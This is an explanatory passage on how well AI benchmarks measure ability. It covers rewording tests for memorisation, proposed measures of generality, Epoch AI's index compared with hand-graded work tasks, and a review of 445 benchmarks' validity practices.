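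A simpler variation keeps the same steps and changes only the numbers or wording. This was enough to identify the small models that had memorised the MATH test. Bean and colleagues recommend adding reworded questions to benchmarks because language models can be sensitive to small changes in phrasing. If the score does not drop, the model was not just repeating memorised answers, but it may still be using a memorised method that would fail on a longer problem.

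### Do tests of intelligence predict usefulness?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to measuring intelligence at all. They compared models' ARC scores with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose between chatbot answers, and with scores on tasks such as extracting names from text. The models that did best on ARC were often not the best on the other measures. This is limited evidence against ARC, because people on LMArena may prefer an answer for its style, and a test of learning ability need not match current popularity.

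They argue that researchers should measure generality, or how well a model does across many tasks, without assuming that a single underlying ability explains it. They first define generality as average performance:

$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[f_M(t)\big]$$

where *f* is model *M*'s score on task *t*, and *Q* sets how often each task occurs. Testing on *n* tasks instead of one also makes the average more reliable. By their calculation, the possible gap between measured and true performance shrinks by a factor of about √*n*, so 100 tasks would make it about ten times smaller. This holds for further tasks drawn from *Q*, not for new kinds of task.

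Dhar and colleagues then argue that the average is not enough, because two models with the same average can fail in different places. They propose a second measure, 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of a model's successes across levels of difficulty. Suppose tasks have four levels of difficulty. One model solves every task on the two easiest levels and none on the other two, while another solves half the tasks on every level. Both average 50%, but replacing the integrals in the formula with sums gives the first model 1.41 and the second 0.63, so the more predictable model counts as more general. A perfect model would get only 0.45 because its successes cover every level, so this measure makes sense only alongside the average.

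Chollet pointed out that a high average may show only that developers prepared for each task. Both approaches also depend on someone's choice of tasks, which Dhar and colleagues need for *Q* and Chollet needs for the scope and the values ω.

### Equal on an index, 17 points apart at work

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether a broad average better predicts usefulness. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared them on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard expected of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard.

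The index therefore did not show a large difference, even though it covers far more than ARC does. ARC-AGI-3 did not show one either, since GPT-6.2 scored 100% on it and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%. The opposite had happened a month earlier, when GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but both averaged 65% on the work tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

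An overall score can hide different strengths. Lee splits the index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on maths but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Hong and colleagues say that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the benchmarks. Their tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, where a program can't easily check the result.

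The 17-point gap may reflect Epoch's work as much as the models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October comparison used only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

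Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a different winner in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used another set of 206 work tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although they rated it poorly at software engineering. Dhar and colleagues are right that an ARC score is a poor way to choose a model for a job, but a broad average is also a poor way. A company would learn more by testing the leading models on a sample of its own tasks.

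### How well benchmarks support their claims

Scores often give only weak support to the claims based on them. For the review described at the start, Bean and colleagues searched more than 46,000 conference papers, and 29 experts examined the 445 benchmarks that met the review's criteria. Of those benchmarks, 18.5% were about reasoning.

About 22% of the benchmarks did not define the ability they were meant to measure, and almost half of the definitions given were contested. Most benchmarks also measured an ability with several parts, so a single score can't show which part caused a failure. Acting as an agent, for example, involves understanding a request, planning and producing output in the right format.

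In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from datasets chosen for convenience, and in another 27.0% some did. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, which would justify extending a score to similar questions outside the test. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about a third compared models with people. Exact match was by far the most common metric, used at least partly by 81.3%.

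These figures are approximate, because when two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52). The review also stops in 2024 and covers six conferences, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own websites.

Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring any skill that could distort a score. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it had better tools for remembering its earlier reasoning. The higher score is the better figure if the test is meant to measure how well a model works out rules, because poor note-taking should not lower the score. ARC Prize believes a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and on that view the lower score is more informative.
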